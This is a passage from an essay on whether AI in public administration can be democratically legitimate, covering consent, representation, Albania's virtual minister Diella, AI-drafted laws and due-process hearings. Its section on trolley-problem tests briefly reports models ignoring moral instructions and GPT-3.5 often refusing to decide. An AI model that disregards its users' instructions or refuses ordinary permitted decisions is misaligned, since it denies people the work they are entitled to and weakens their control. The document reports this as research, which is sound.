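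The evidence from Jharkhand partly supports both sides. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a randomised trial of the fingerprint checks there. By themselves, the checks did not reduce theft, and they cut benefits by about 10 per cent for households that had not previously linked a number. When the state later used the devices' records to decide how much grain to send to the shops, losses to theft fell a lot, but genuine households also received significantly less.

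The Aadhaar Act requires whoever runs a check to ask these households for consent first, but a family that refuses may go without its grain. Need alone does not invalidate consent, since a patient who will die without an operation can still validly agree to it. But the surgeon is not withholding something the patient already has a right to, whereas Indian law entitles these households to the grain. Making them agree to the check to get it is more like a shop keeping goods you have paid for until you sign something.

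The government could reply that every welfare system asks for proof of identity, and that a dealer who steals grain harms the same families who dislike the checks. These are good reasons to impose some check by law, but they do not show that anyone agreed to one. The government would have a stronger case if it stopped asking for consent and defended the check as a legal condition for receiving grain. It would then have to show that people whose fingerprints fail to match can still get their grain that day by another method.

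### Consenting for other people

Suppose Marta's neighbour freely lets the benefits office use his records to train its scoring model. The model is trained on his records and thousands like them, and it links irregular shifts to overpayments. Marta, who refused to share anything, now gets a worse score because she works irregular shifts.

Lazar raises this problem about digital platforms. When people share data, companies can draw inferences about others who did not agree, and nobody has the authority to accept such burdens on other people's behalf. Information from other people often affects us without our consent, as when a witness testifies against a defendant. But legislatures and courts set the rules for testimony, and the witness cannot change them by signing a form. If Lazar is right, training data needs publicly set rules too. Collecting more individual consent forms would not help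 Marta, because the decision affects everyone and so has to be made publicly.

Engin and colleagues argue that people not yet born will live under today's digital systems without having consented to them, and that this makes the systems less legitimate even if everyone alive approves. Stated so broadly, the argument would also count against every constitution and most dams, since these too affect people born after they were approved. Hume observed that if one generation died all at once and another replaced it, as happens with silkworms and butterflies, each could choose its own government. But because people are born and die every hour, he argued, stability requires newcomers to follow, more or less, the arrangements they find.

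Hume's reply does not refute a narrower argument by Engin and colleagues, who warn that governments can adopt technical systems that future publics will be unable to reverse. A parliament can quickly repeal an ordinary benefits law. But suppose a benefits office has run on one vendor's software for thirty years, and all the caseworkers who knew how to assess claims by hand have retired. Parliament could vote to remove the software, but claimants might then go unpaid for months. Later voters would be subject to a decision they had not made and could not realistically undo.

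Offices could reduce this danger by keeping some trained staff, owning their data and practising working without the system, as hospitals do for power cuts. Later voters could then still refuse the system, although these measures wouldn't obtain anyone's consent in advance.

### If consent was always a fiction

If Hume and Simmons are right, all of this may seem irrelevant. Marta never agreed to let human caseworkers govern her, so replacing them with software takes away no consent she had given.

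Chung and Schiff run into this difficulty when they compare AI in public governance with the standards of five social contract theorists and find that it falls short of all of them. Hobbes's theory calls for a clearly responsible authority, which disappears when designers, vendors and departments all blame one another. Locke's requires a way out. Rousseau wanted citizens to be the authors of the laws they obey, and Rawls wanted institutions that people could justify to one another as free and equal. Nozick, a libertarian, cared about voluntary agreement and freedom from coercion. But Chung and Schiff do not apply the same standards to the older human bureaucracy. A claimant in 1960 had no more of a way out than Marta has, and Rousseau would have objected strongly to caseworkers applying rules that no claimant had helped to write. Many of the deficits they find therefore belong to modern government,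 and it is unclear how many AI has added.

The objection succeeds as a point about individual consent but is weaker against the public's continuing ability to agree or refuse. Rawls, in his reading of Locke, distinguished the "originating consent" that sets up a government from the "joining consent" by which people accept an existing one. The conquests and usurpations Hume cites count mainly against originating consent. Hume himself wrote that the people's inclinations are often consulted under a settled constitution, and that their consent counts for least when a new government takes over. So even on his account, people under a settled government often have some say that they could lose.

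Much of what people could lose is the power to withdraw consent. Consent makes it permissible for someone to do what would otherwise be wrong, and withdrawing it makes the act wrong again. Lazar argues that authorisation works in the same way, so citizens need to know whether they are still authorising something and how to stop. Elections let them stop, but only if the next government can carry out the change. A minister can tell caseworkers to stop chasing a certain kind of debt and expect most of them to stop within days, but one who inherits a vendor's scoring model may struggle to find out which of its results come from the policy that voters have just rejected. A well-documented program, though, might be easier to change than the habits of ten thousand officials, so the effect depends a good deal on how the department bought and built the program.

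This reply also has limits. No individual could ever withdraw the public's agreement alone, and a minority that always loses elections can barely use the power to withdraw it. Benefits software rarely decides elections. AI therefore threatens only Marta's small share in a collective power to say no, which is less than talk of "lost consent" suggests.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Some scholars want to strengthen that power by involving the public before a system starts running. Chung and Schiff suggest "deliberative opt-in windows" for AI tax systems, during which citizens could review and challenge new rules. The term "opt-in" overstates the choice citizens would have, because nobody will be able to opt out of tax. Still, it is much better to challenge a rule before it has led to thousands of demand letters.

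Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, goes much further. The proposal builds on constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which developers write a list of principles and train a model to follow them, partly by using AI feedback on how well its answers fit the list. Abiri thinks that publishing the list helps people see and debate the general rules a model should follow, but that a private company that writes it is making political choices for a community that never asked it to. Abiri proposes that the public write the list through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. The law would then require developers to train every frontier model (one of the most capable available) used in the country on that list, or give them strong incentives to do so, whether a company or the government runs the model.

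Abiri calls this a thought experiment because it assumes that AI will transform power relationships and that constitutional AI works as its developers say. The second assumption matters a great deal for consent, because if the model doesn't follow the text people agreed to, they haven't agreed to what it actually does.

Even if a model followed its principles perfectly, they would not settle Marta's claim. The office could not work out from "treat claimants with dignity" whether to demand more evidence at a risk score of 60 or of 80, and Abiri accepts that published principles do little to explain individual decisions. The scheme would also exclude many public systems, such as fingerprint readers and rent formulas, because nobody trains them on a constitution. For the systems it does cover, the proposal is closer to Rousseau's shared authorship than to Locke's consent, since people who lose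 the argument over the text must live under it anyway. To keep the agreement current, the public would need a regular way to amend the constitution, and developers would have to retrain their models after each amendment.

Companies have tried smaller versions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Their list overlapped by roughly half with the company's own. An experimental model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on the company's list, and was about as capable. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people around the world and revised some of its published rules for model behavior. Ordinary people can evidently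 produce usable principles without much training. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, and the participants had no power to stop a release.

A 2024 exercise in Taiwan came closer to public authority. The government texted randomly chosen people, and about 450 of them deliberated online about deceptive content, including fraudulent advertisements that used AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. Later that year the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with new duties for advertising platforms. But the participants discussed how to regulate private platforms, not whether a machine should decide their own claims on the state. A benefits office could hold a similar assembly about its scoring model and promise beforehand to switch the model off if the assembly rejected it. Without such a promise, inviting more people would make the consultation more representative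 but would not give them a way to refuse the model.

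## Representation: tracing a machine's decision back to voters

Marta has probably never sat in a citizens' assembly, because they are rare. If she objects that she never agreed to the scoring model, the benefits office can answer that people she helped elect agreed to it for her. Whether that is a good answer depends on what it takes to represent someone, and on whether anyone can trace the decision about her rent back to the people she voted for.

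### What a representative is

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes several meanings of representation. Under authorisation, which Pitkin traced to Hobbes, people give a representative the right to act for them and are bound by what the representative does. Under accountability, a representative must answer to voters later. Pitkin found both ideas incomplete because neither specifies what a representative should do between elections. A parliament can also represent a country by resembling it, with similar proportions of women, farmers and renters. A flag or a monarch represents a country as a symbol, through the feelings that symbol evokes. In Pitkin's fullest sense, representing people means looking after their interests while responding to their wishes, and explaining oneself when the two conflict.

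Software could closely resemble the people it represents. Engel's *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how political campaigns may build "digital twins" of a population to predict how people will vote. Simulated claimants could match real ones far more closely than most parliaments match their electorates. But Pitkin objected that voters can hold people to account only for what they do, not for what they are, and that a typical person may make poor laws. Software can also become a symbol quite easily, since that only requires people to respond to it.

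Authorisation and accountability are harder. Parliament can pass a law under which a program's output binds Marta, and voters can elect a government that switches the program off. But accountability affects officials mostly in advance, because they want to keep their jobs and avoid having to explain themselves to a committee. A scoring model has no job to lose, so the prospect of being held to account doesn't affect its output. Engin and colleagues argue that answering for decisions is part of what governing is, and they want a human to remain answerable for any decision that exercises governing authority, however capable AI agents become.

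A machine might come closest to representing Marta by acting for her. A good AI agent could notice that she qualifies for a payment she has not claimed, and revise its result when she objects. Many claimants get less than that from an overworked office. The agent would still not be her representative in the formal senses. It could do all this without anyone she elected having chosen it or being answerable for it, so authorisation and accountability have to come from the people around the machine.

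### From the polling station to the benefits office

The chain of authorisation from voters to Marta's caseworker passes down legal powers as well as jobs. Parliament passes an act that says who qualifies for help with rent and gives a minister the power to decide claims. The minister makes detailed regulations under the act, and the department tells the caseworker how to apply them. These steps pass power from the voters to the caseworker, and without them she could not refuse Marta's claim.

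When Marta complains to her member of parliament, the member writes to the minister, whose staff ask the office manager, who asks the caseworker what happened. The answer returns to Marta along the same chain. Every link is weak. Engel points out that a voter cannot really verify that she influenced anything, and a single vote almost never decides an election. Ministers have not met most of their caseworkers. The chain still works reasonably well, because the chance of an awkward question from parliament makes managers careful in the many cases nobody asks about.

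Now suppose the office demands more evidence from anyone whose risk score is above 60. An engineer at the vendor may have set that figure as a default, and a project manager at the office may have left it alone. The figure does not appear in any regulation, and the caseworker cannot explain it. When Marta's member of parliament sends a letter, the office forwards the letter to the vendor, which may reply that the figure is commercially confidential.

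The minister could repair this break by putting the cut-off in regulations that parliament can reject. But a learned model contains millions of other numbers, and no minister can adopt them one by one. She would have to adopt the model as a whole, after seeing tests of how it treats different kinds of claimants, and then answer for the results. Ministers already do something similar when they answer for thousands of caseworkers whose thoughts they cannot inspect.

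### Two legal tests

German constitutional law requires the chain. Engel explains that an act of government should have both substantive and personal legitimacy. Substantive legitimacy comes from a statute, because parliament must explicitly permit any interference with someone's freedom or property. For personal legitimacy, the official must have been appointed through decisions that lead back to the government and, through it, to parliament. A properly appointed caseworker who docks Marta's wages without a statutory basis lacks substantive legitimacy, while a stranger who applies the statute perfectly lacks personal legitimacy.

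Software is in much the same position as the stranger. German law does allow exceptions, and private bodies may exercise delegated powers if there is an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. The Federal Constitutional Court also looks at the overall level of legitimacy, so tight statutory control can partly make up for a weak link of appointment. This helps explain section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, which lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. A person adds little when the statute fixes the answer, so the formula for Marta's rent award could qualify. A learned score could not qualify if it were used to make a judgment that the statute leaves open.

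British law connects an official's decision to voters through the minister. During the Second World War, the Commissioners of Works requisitioned a factory belonging to a food company called Carltona. A civil servant had signed the letter, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1943. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to perform in person, so officials must act for them, and that an official's decision is legally the minister's own. The minister must answer in parliament for the decision and for giving the work to someone too junior.

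The Carltona principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's 1970s convictions for trying to escape from internment, because the law had required the Secretary of State to consider the detention order personally and a junior minister had done it instead.

Lord Greene's point about workload applies even more strongly to a department with millions of claims. His other reason, that a minister could choose responsible officials for their experience and those officials could explain themselves afterwards, fits software badly. For social security, Parliament avoided the problem by legislating. The Social Security Act 1998 allows the Secretary of State's decisions to be made by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". This gives the software a statutory basis and makes a person responsible for its operation, but that responsibility might mean only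 keeping the computer running. That was tolerable when the computer applied a fixed formula. With an AI agent, the officer could do the job well without knowing why the agent suspended Marta's payment.

Citizens can be worse off when the law does not treat software's output as a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a letter that appeared to say a lump sum would settle his tax debt, including interest. A tax officer had generated the letter from a template without checking the text. The majority of the Full Federal Court held that the tax office had made no decision to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the office was not bound by its letter.

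### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a piece of software called Diella would be minister for public procurement. Diella had started in January 2025 as a government chatbot. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*. Under the plan, as summarised in Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella would assess every bid for public contracts independently and objectively, and Albania would become a country where tenders were "100% free of corruption".

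President Bajram Begaj's decrees of 12 and 15 September, which appointed Rama and his cabinet, were more modest. Each made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person who answered to parliament was responsible for the software. When Rama presented Diella to parliament as an avatar in traditional Albanian dress, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. An actor, Anila Bisha, later sued the government for using her face and voice without permission. The government denies this.

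In December 2025 prosecutors obtained house arrest for the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that had built Albania's AI minister, and measures against six other people (Tirana Times, 2025). They were investigating 12 tenders, mostly for maintaining servers, that they suspected AKSHI had decided in advance, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports further allegations, including kickbacks hidden in wine boxes and the kidnapping of an entrepreneur to make him drop appeals against AKSHI tenders. Authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had indicted nobody, and in October the former director was still under investigation and had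 to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and the allegations do not show that anyone tampered with it. But they matter to Rama's promise, because while an impartial program can take discretion away from the officials who award contracts, some of it passes to whoever maintains the program, chooses its data and can change its settings. If the allegations are true, Albania was proposing to protect tenders from corruption with a system run by an agency that had been rigging them.

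Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the two provisions. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility found nowhere in the constitution or the law, bypassing the safeguards for appointing ministers. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026.

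Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's announcement, which includes a general statement about AI. The court said the issue was new to it. It held, based on the rule of law, that using AI cannot change the constitutional order for exercising public powers or for responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers.

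The lawmakers lost for different reasons, all concerning the court's jurisdiction. The court can review normative acts, which lay down general rules, but it found that these provisions affected only the prime minister as an individual and created no new powers or structures. It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the lawmakers were not a party to any such dispute or directly harmed by one. It can also review the eligibility and appointment of constitutional office-holders, but it found no office-holder in this case, despite the wording of the decrees.

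The court's full reasons, published on 9 November, explain the last point. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program that has no legal capacity or rights of its own and is used as a tool for processing data in public procurement. The rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

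The court held, more or less, that Albania had not appointed an AI minister, so it did not rule that a government may appoint one. In principle, this protects the chain of authorisation, because a company that lost a tender on Diella's decision alone could cite the ruling to argue that nobody with the power to make that decision had made it. Oddly, it also means that the less a virtual minister resembles a real one, the harder it is to challenge its appointment, and the decrees that call Diella a minister remain in force.

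Diella is also still called a minister. On 17 November, a headline from the public broadcaster had "Minister Diella" presenting a new procurement system (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Rama now says that technology will support each step but humans will make the decisions, according to the government page *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë* (Media and Information Agency). That is a much smaller role than independently assessing every bid. In Pitkin's terms, Diella has so far been mainly a symbol.

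### Software that drafts the rules

A machine can also enter the chain higher up, where lawmakers write the rules. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The draft included provisions the councillor had not requested, such as a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter. All 36 members of the council voted for it, and the councillor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it.

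National governments are now planning to use AI on a larger scale to draft laws and regulations. The United Arab Emirates set up an office in 2025 to draft and amend laws with AI, and expected lawmaking to become 70 per cent faster. In the United States, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation intended to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The department's general counsel told staff that the rules didn't need to be perfect, only "good enough".

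The chain of authority from voters to decisions breaks in different places in these cases, if at all. Porto Alegre's councillors had a mandate and voted to adopt the text, so the ordinance is as properly authorised as any other. American regulators are unelected, and their authority depends on an act of Congress and on their own reasoned judgment about how to apply it. They cannot exercise that judgment if they approve drafts without reading them. In the Emirates, where rulers inherit office, voters already had hardly any say over legislation.

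Elected politicians have long voted on words that other people wrote, including government lawyers and lobbyists. But a minister can ask the lawyer why a clause is there, and everyone knows roughly what the lobbyist wants. The public seems to care whether this help comes from people or from AI. *AI and the Erosion of Law’s Moral Authority* reports experiments in which people granted a statute less moral authority the more its legislators had used AI. This is evidence about descriptive legitimacy, and such attitudes could fade as the practice becomes familiar.

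Engel sees advantages for legislators, who could simulate the effects of alternative rules, take in much more information and adjust a law as results come in. They could also write far more specific rules, which would move decisions from administrators to legislators. This would strengthen representation if legislators could review the rules themselves, but they could not read ten thousand of them, and much of the power might end up with whoever prepared them.

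Engel is not very worried about invented facts in drafts, because human supervisors usually spot them. Engel and two other legal scholars have tested for moral assumptions, which are harder to spot.

### What four models did with a runaway trolley

In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave three OpenAI models 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas. In the basic version, a trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one other person. A utilitarian pulls the lever because it saves more lives. A deontologist holds that people have a duty not to trade one life for another, however many lives the trade would save. The models were considerably more utilitarian than the human participants. When the researchers told the models to reason deontologically, GPT-4 practically ignored the instruction. The newer o3-mini followed it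 but did not balance the two approaches when asked to. GPT-3.5 was easier to steer but often refused to decide.

Engel's 2026 paper reports a further test on Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, using three dilemmas and the human answers from the earlier study. All four models were readier than people to pull the lever. They disagreed about pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and about sacrificing a patient who would otherwise survive to save five others. Claude was very reluctant in both cases, while the other three were quite willing. They also differed in how far instructions could move them:

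| Model | Response to moral instructions |
|---|---|
| Gemini | Followed both utilitarian and deontological instructions fairly well |
| Mistral | Shifted somewhat |
| Llama | Hardly moved |
| Claude | Resisted deciding on utilitarian grounds |

The study presents its dilemmas about whom to run over only as a proof of concept, and no parliament will put such questions to a chatbot. These OpenAI models have also been replaced several times since, so the particular leanings may have changed. The more lasting result is that models differ morally in ways their suppliers do not disclose, and that telling a model which principles to use may not work. For a legislator this can be a constitutional matter. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the government shoot down hijacked aircraft, ruling that human dignity forbids the state to weigh some lives against others. A ministry's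 lawyers would notice if a model proposed that law again, but they might well miss the same reasoning in a formula for hospital waiting lists that makes a small group worse off to benefit everyone else.

Engel and colleagues argue that democratically legitimate bodies, not the designers of language models, should decide whose morality a law follows. Engel adds that private firms make all the leading models and that, apart from France's Mistral, the serious competitors come from the United States or China. Outsiders do not know how far those two governments influence them. A parliament could reduce its dependence by running tests like these before it adopts a model, repeating them after every update and comparing drafts from several suppliers. It would still have to notice any bias that all the suppliers' models shared, such as the one all four models showed about the lever.

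### One government's software in another's hands

A government may control its software completely and still be accountable for it to the wrong voters. Engin and colleagues include accountability across devolved and international boundaries among the possible weaknesses of arrangements for digital government, and Britain's housing benefit is an example of this weakness. Local councils administer the benefit, but the national Department for Work and Pensions built a model that picks out claims for them to check. In a pilot, 64 per cent of the claims it flagged as high-risk were wrong. In regular use the figure was nearer a third, according to records that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained in 2024. Councils had reviewed more than 200,000 people whose claims were correct.

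A tenant who complains about such a review will go to her local councillors, because their staff wrote to her. The councillors did not choose the model and cannot change it, while the minister who can change it did not send the letter. Each government can truthfully blame the other, and the tenant can vote in both elections but cannot use either vote very effectively. A written agreement could help if it made one government answerable for the model's errors and gave the council the right to switch the model off.

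In the United States, a similar arrangement affects who may vote. In 2025 the federal government expanded SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, so that states could run entire voter rolls through it. Texas checked more than 18 million registrations and reported finding 2,724 "potential noncitizens". County officials soon found that some of these people had already proved their citizenship. If a state removes such a voter by mistake, she loses her say over the officials who answer to voters, including those who could correct the error.

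### AI on the voters' side

Citizens can use AI too, not only governments. Engel argues that AI makes it much easier to find like-minded people and organise them. New parties such as the Greens took decades to establish themselves, but groups that existing parties ignore may now be able to do so sooner. A movement that forms before election day can change the result, which a lone voter almost never does.

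In Japan, the AI engineer Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an online avatar that answered thousands of voters' questions. He lost, but Team Mirai, the party he founded in May 2025, won a seat in the upper house two months later. The example is encouraging, but one party with an unusually technical founder doesn't prove that barriers to entering politics have fallen for warehouse workers. Engel also warns that easier entry makes party systems more fluid and harder to stabilize.

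Voters could also ask a language model which party comes closest to their views, or what would have to happen for a policy they want to pass. Most people now go by a few issues, a candidate they like or the party they chose last time, so the standard to beat is low, but chatbots have not always met it. Before the 2025 Dutch election, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots profiles of voters with known preferences. In 56 per cent of cases they put one of the same two parties first, whatever the profile. Newer models may do better, and an independent body could test them before each election. Parties can use these tools too. Engel notes that a candidate can send each voter a personalised message that leaves out the parts of the programme that voter would dislike.

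AI may help most in letting people be heard between elections, because governments often ask for more opinions than they can read. In 2025 the Scottish government used Consult, a tool built by the UK government, to sort more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures, and officials found that the themes it identified closely matched their own. Language models also make it easier to fake public opinion. Investigators in New York found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to an American regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake, even before language models could word each one differently. A department that counts how often a theme appears will be easy to fool. It may also overlook the one claimant who explains that the model wrongly treats irregular shifts as a sign of dishonesty, unless an official reads her original response.

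## Procedure: hearings, reasons and an impartial decision-maker

People who answer a consultation are trying to change a rule for everyone. Marta also wants someone to listen to her about her own rent. Many legal systems give people a right to a hearing when an authority applies a law to them in particular, but nobody has an individual right to one before parliament passes the law.

A fair procedure usually has five parts. Marta needs notice, in a letter that reaches her in time and explains what the office proposes to do and why. She needs a hearing, where she can give her side and answer the evidence against her. The decision-maker must be impartial, which rules out the caseworker who accused her. She should get reasons for the decision, and be able to appeal if she thinks they are bad. These parts depend on one another, since Marta cannot prepare for a hearing if all she learns from the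 letter is that her risk score was 82. American lawyers call this due process, after the clauses in their constitution that forbid the state to take anyone's life, liberty or property without it.

### Welfare in New York

In the late 1960s New York City stopped Juan DeJesus's welfare payments because he had refused counselling for drug addiction. DeJesus said he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he sued, and his case became part of *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1970.

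By then the city had adopted a procedure for ending payments. A caseworker first discussed any doubts with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that payments should end, the recipient got a letter giving the reasons and seven days' notice. The recipient could ask a more senior official to review the decision and could send a written statement, but a full hearing came only after payments had stopped.

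The Court accepted the letter but found the rest of the procedure inadequate. It held that before their payments end, recipients must have a hearing where they can speak, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they can find one. An impartial official who took no part in the original decision must base the ruling on the evidence given at the hearing and state the reasons for it.

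The majority's arguments were largely practical. Many recipients could not write well, and nobody can adjust a written statement to the points that turn out to matter to the official. The caseworker who had gathered the facts against them could not be trusted to speak for them. Above all, people who qualify for welfare have nothing else to live on while they wait, and looking for food and rent leaves them little time to fight the decision. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating, and that the majority had simply weighed one interest against another, so nobody could predict "what tomorrow's balance will be".

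The right to question witnesses is the hardest part of *Goldberg* to apply to software. The Court wanted recipients to see the evidence so that they could show it was untrue, particularly when it came from people who might be forgetful or malicious. A risk score can also be wrong, and the official who relies on it may know nothing about how the vendor's model produced it.

### Accuracy, respect and being bound

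The simplest reason to hold hearings is that they prevent mistakes. Marta may know that her employer listed one of her shifts twice, and the office will probably not find this out unless it asks her. But accuracy can't be the only aim of a procedure. Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, points out that courts refuse to reopen final judgments even when someone could now show they were wrong. A system that got every case right would also be monstrous if each person in a dispute had to devote her whole life to it. People who value procedure for its accuracy therefore have to balance accuracy against the time and money it takes.

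On a second account, a hearing shows respect for the person. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, Pasquale (2021) argues that bureaucracies owe people the chance to plead their case to someone who can understand from experience what it is like to lose an income or go to prison. He draws on the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who think that anyone who judges others in a democracy should also be open to judgment, even if this makes decisions no more accurate. A caseworker, unlike a program, could lose her job and apply for help with her rent. Whether people feel better treated by a human is a separate question, which experiments can test.

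Solum doubts that respect can explain the right to a hearing. Colleagues who shut you out of a meeting insult you if you were entitled to attend, Solum argues, but if you had no right to be there, you should accept the exclusion gracefully. So the insult depends on the right and cannot create it. This seems too quick to me as a general rule about insults, because doctors who discuss a patient at her bedside as if she were absent insult her whether or not she has a right to join in. But Solum is right that an office cannot work out from respect alone which decisions call for a hearing.

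Solum's own account starts by asking why a person who has lost, and has good reason to think the decision was wrong, should regard it as binding. His answer is that she had the right to follow the case, offer evidence and arguments, and learn the reasons. This answer does not depend on the result being accurate or on any satisfaction she got from speaking. If she used the right, someone considered her points, and if she chose not to, she cannot complain that nobody did. Solum concludes that a final decision made without this right is not legitimate, because she can always object that the decision-maker never heard her side. He means legitimacy in the normative sense, and his question is close to the one a follower of Raz would ask about a letter demanding repayment.

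Solum separates participation from accuracy by imagining a secret criminal court whose verdicts are always correct and which excludes defendants and their lawyers. He calls it Star Chamber, after the old English court. Nothing a defendant said could improve the verdict, but Solum still finds the trial unfair. He finds it in some ways more horrifying if the defendant may watch but must stay silent. A benefits program that never made a mistake but accepted no objections would raise the same problem, with less at stake.

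Solum admits that readers may not share his intuition. A secret court that makes no mistakes is also hard to believe in, so some of the horror may come from doubts about accuracy that the example is supposed to exclude. His comparison with legislation is more persuasive. Most people in a democracy would deny that a benevolent dictator's laws were legitimate, even if the laws were reliably excellent and voters would have approved them.

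### Eldridge and the three factors

Six years after *Goldberg*, the Court considered the case of a man named Eldridge, who had received disability benefits since 1968 for anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that he seemed to have recovered. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The government stopped his benefits that summer. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, but people in his position waited more than a year for a final decision.

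The judgment, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces, set out three factors for courts to weigh:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of any extra safeguard
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would require

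The Court held, by six votes to two, that Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his benefits stopped. Disability benefits are not based on financial need, so losing them for a time would usually do less harm than losing welfare. The decision to stop benefits depended mainly on medical reports, which doctors can present well in writing. Eldridge could also see his file and respond to the agency's reasons before it made a final decision. Hearings for everyone who asked would be expensive, and the money might come from funds for other claimants.

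Mashaw soon criticised the Court in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* for concentrating on technique and neglecting the values that due process serves. Pasquale complains more specifically that courts applying the three factors have often ignored how a shortened procedure affects a claimant's dignity.

### When a better machine removes the hearing

Some invented numbers show how the test responds to automation. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to 100,000 people a year, and 10 per cent of these decisions are wrong. A hearing before the money stops would cost $50 and correct 60 per cent of the errors. Each wrongful termination does the claimant $1,200 worth of harm, such as an eviction, that later back pay would not put right. The value of a hearing in an average case is

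error rate × share of errors corrected × harm = 0.10 × 0.60 × $1,200 = $72

This is more than the hearing costs, so the office should hold one. Now suppose the office buys a program that gets only 4 per cent of cases wrong. A hearing is then worth 0.04 × 0.60 × $1,200 = $28.80, and the office no longer has to provide it. With the other figures unchanged, a hearing's value equals its cost at an error rate of just under 7 per cent. But the program still wrongly stops 4,000 people's money, and hearings would have restored it to 2,400 of them.

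| System | People still wrongly cut off | Harm to them | Cost of hearings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, no hearings | 10,000 | $12m | $0 | $12m |
| Officials, with hearings | 4,000 | $4.8m | $5m | $9.8m |
| Program, no hearings | 4,000 | $4.8m | $0 | $4.8m |
| Program, with hearings | 1,600 | $1.92m | $5m | $6.92m |

An office that replaces its officials and hearings with the program alone still wrongly cuts off 4,000 people. Claimants as a group are no better protected than before. The only gain is that the office saves the $5 million it spent on hearing them, less the price of the program.

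Judges do not calculate this mechanically. In *Mathews*, the parties offered reversal rates from 3.3 per cent of all decisions to 58.6 per cent of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed, but the Court said that bare statistics seldom settle whether a procedure is fair, and that cost alone is not decisive. The Court was considering only whether a hearing must take place before benefits stop. It repeated that a person must have some kind of hearing before losing such benefits for good, so the office in the example could postpone hearings until after benefits stop but could not abolish them.

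On the accuracy account, the result is right if the numbers are, since the $5 million could do more good elsewhere. But the numbers assume that everyone gets a hearing. Suppose the office holds hearings only on request, and 10,000 people ask for one, including half of the 4,000 whose cases were wrongly decided. One hearing in five concerns a real error, and the average hearing is worth $144. The Court in *Mathews* expected most people to request hearings if their benefits continued in the meantime, which would lower the share of hearings that concern real errors. But if hearings were held quickly, people would have less reason to request one just to keep receiving benefits.

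Hearings may also correct a smaller share of errors when decisions are automated, because claimants will find it harder to show what went wrong if nobody can explain the program's result. Even at the original error rate of 10 per cent, a hearing that corrected only a fifth of the errors would be worth $24. An office could therefore reduce its duty to hold hearings by making its decisions harder to challenge, which is surely not what the Court intended. *Adaptable Due Process* observes that American welfare recipients find automated decisions difficult to challenge, and that many who now have to work risk their jobs by taking time off for a hearing. It suggests that courts may need to weigh the *Mathews* factors again.

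Someone who cares about respect would object to the calculation itself. The program's lower error rate does not help people who wanted to be heard, including the 96,000 whose benefits the office was right to stop. But respect may not require a $50 hearing. A ten-minute phone call with an official who has read the file and can change the decision might be enough, and might also be cheap enough to pass the *Mathews* test. The respect account is less helpful in deciding how much procedure to provide, because other claimants also deserve respect and may need the money more than the hearing.

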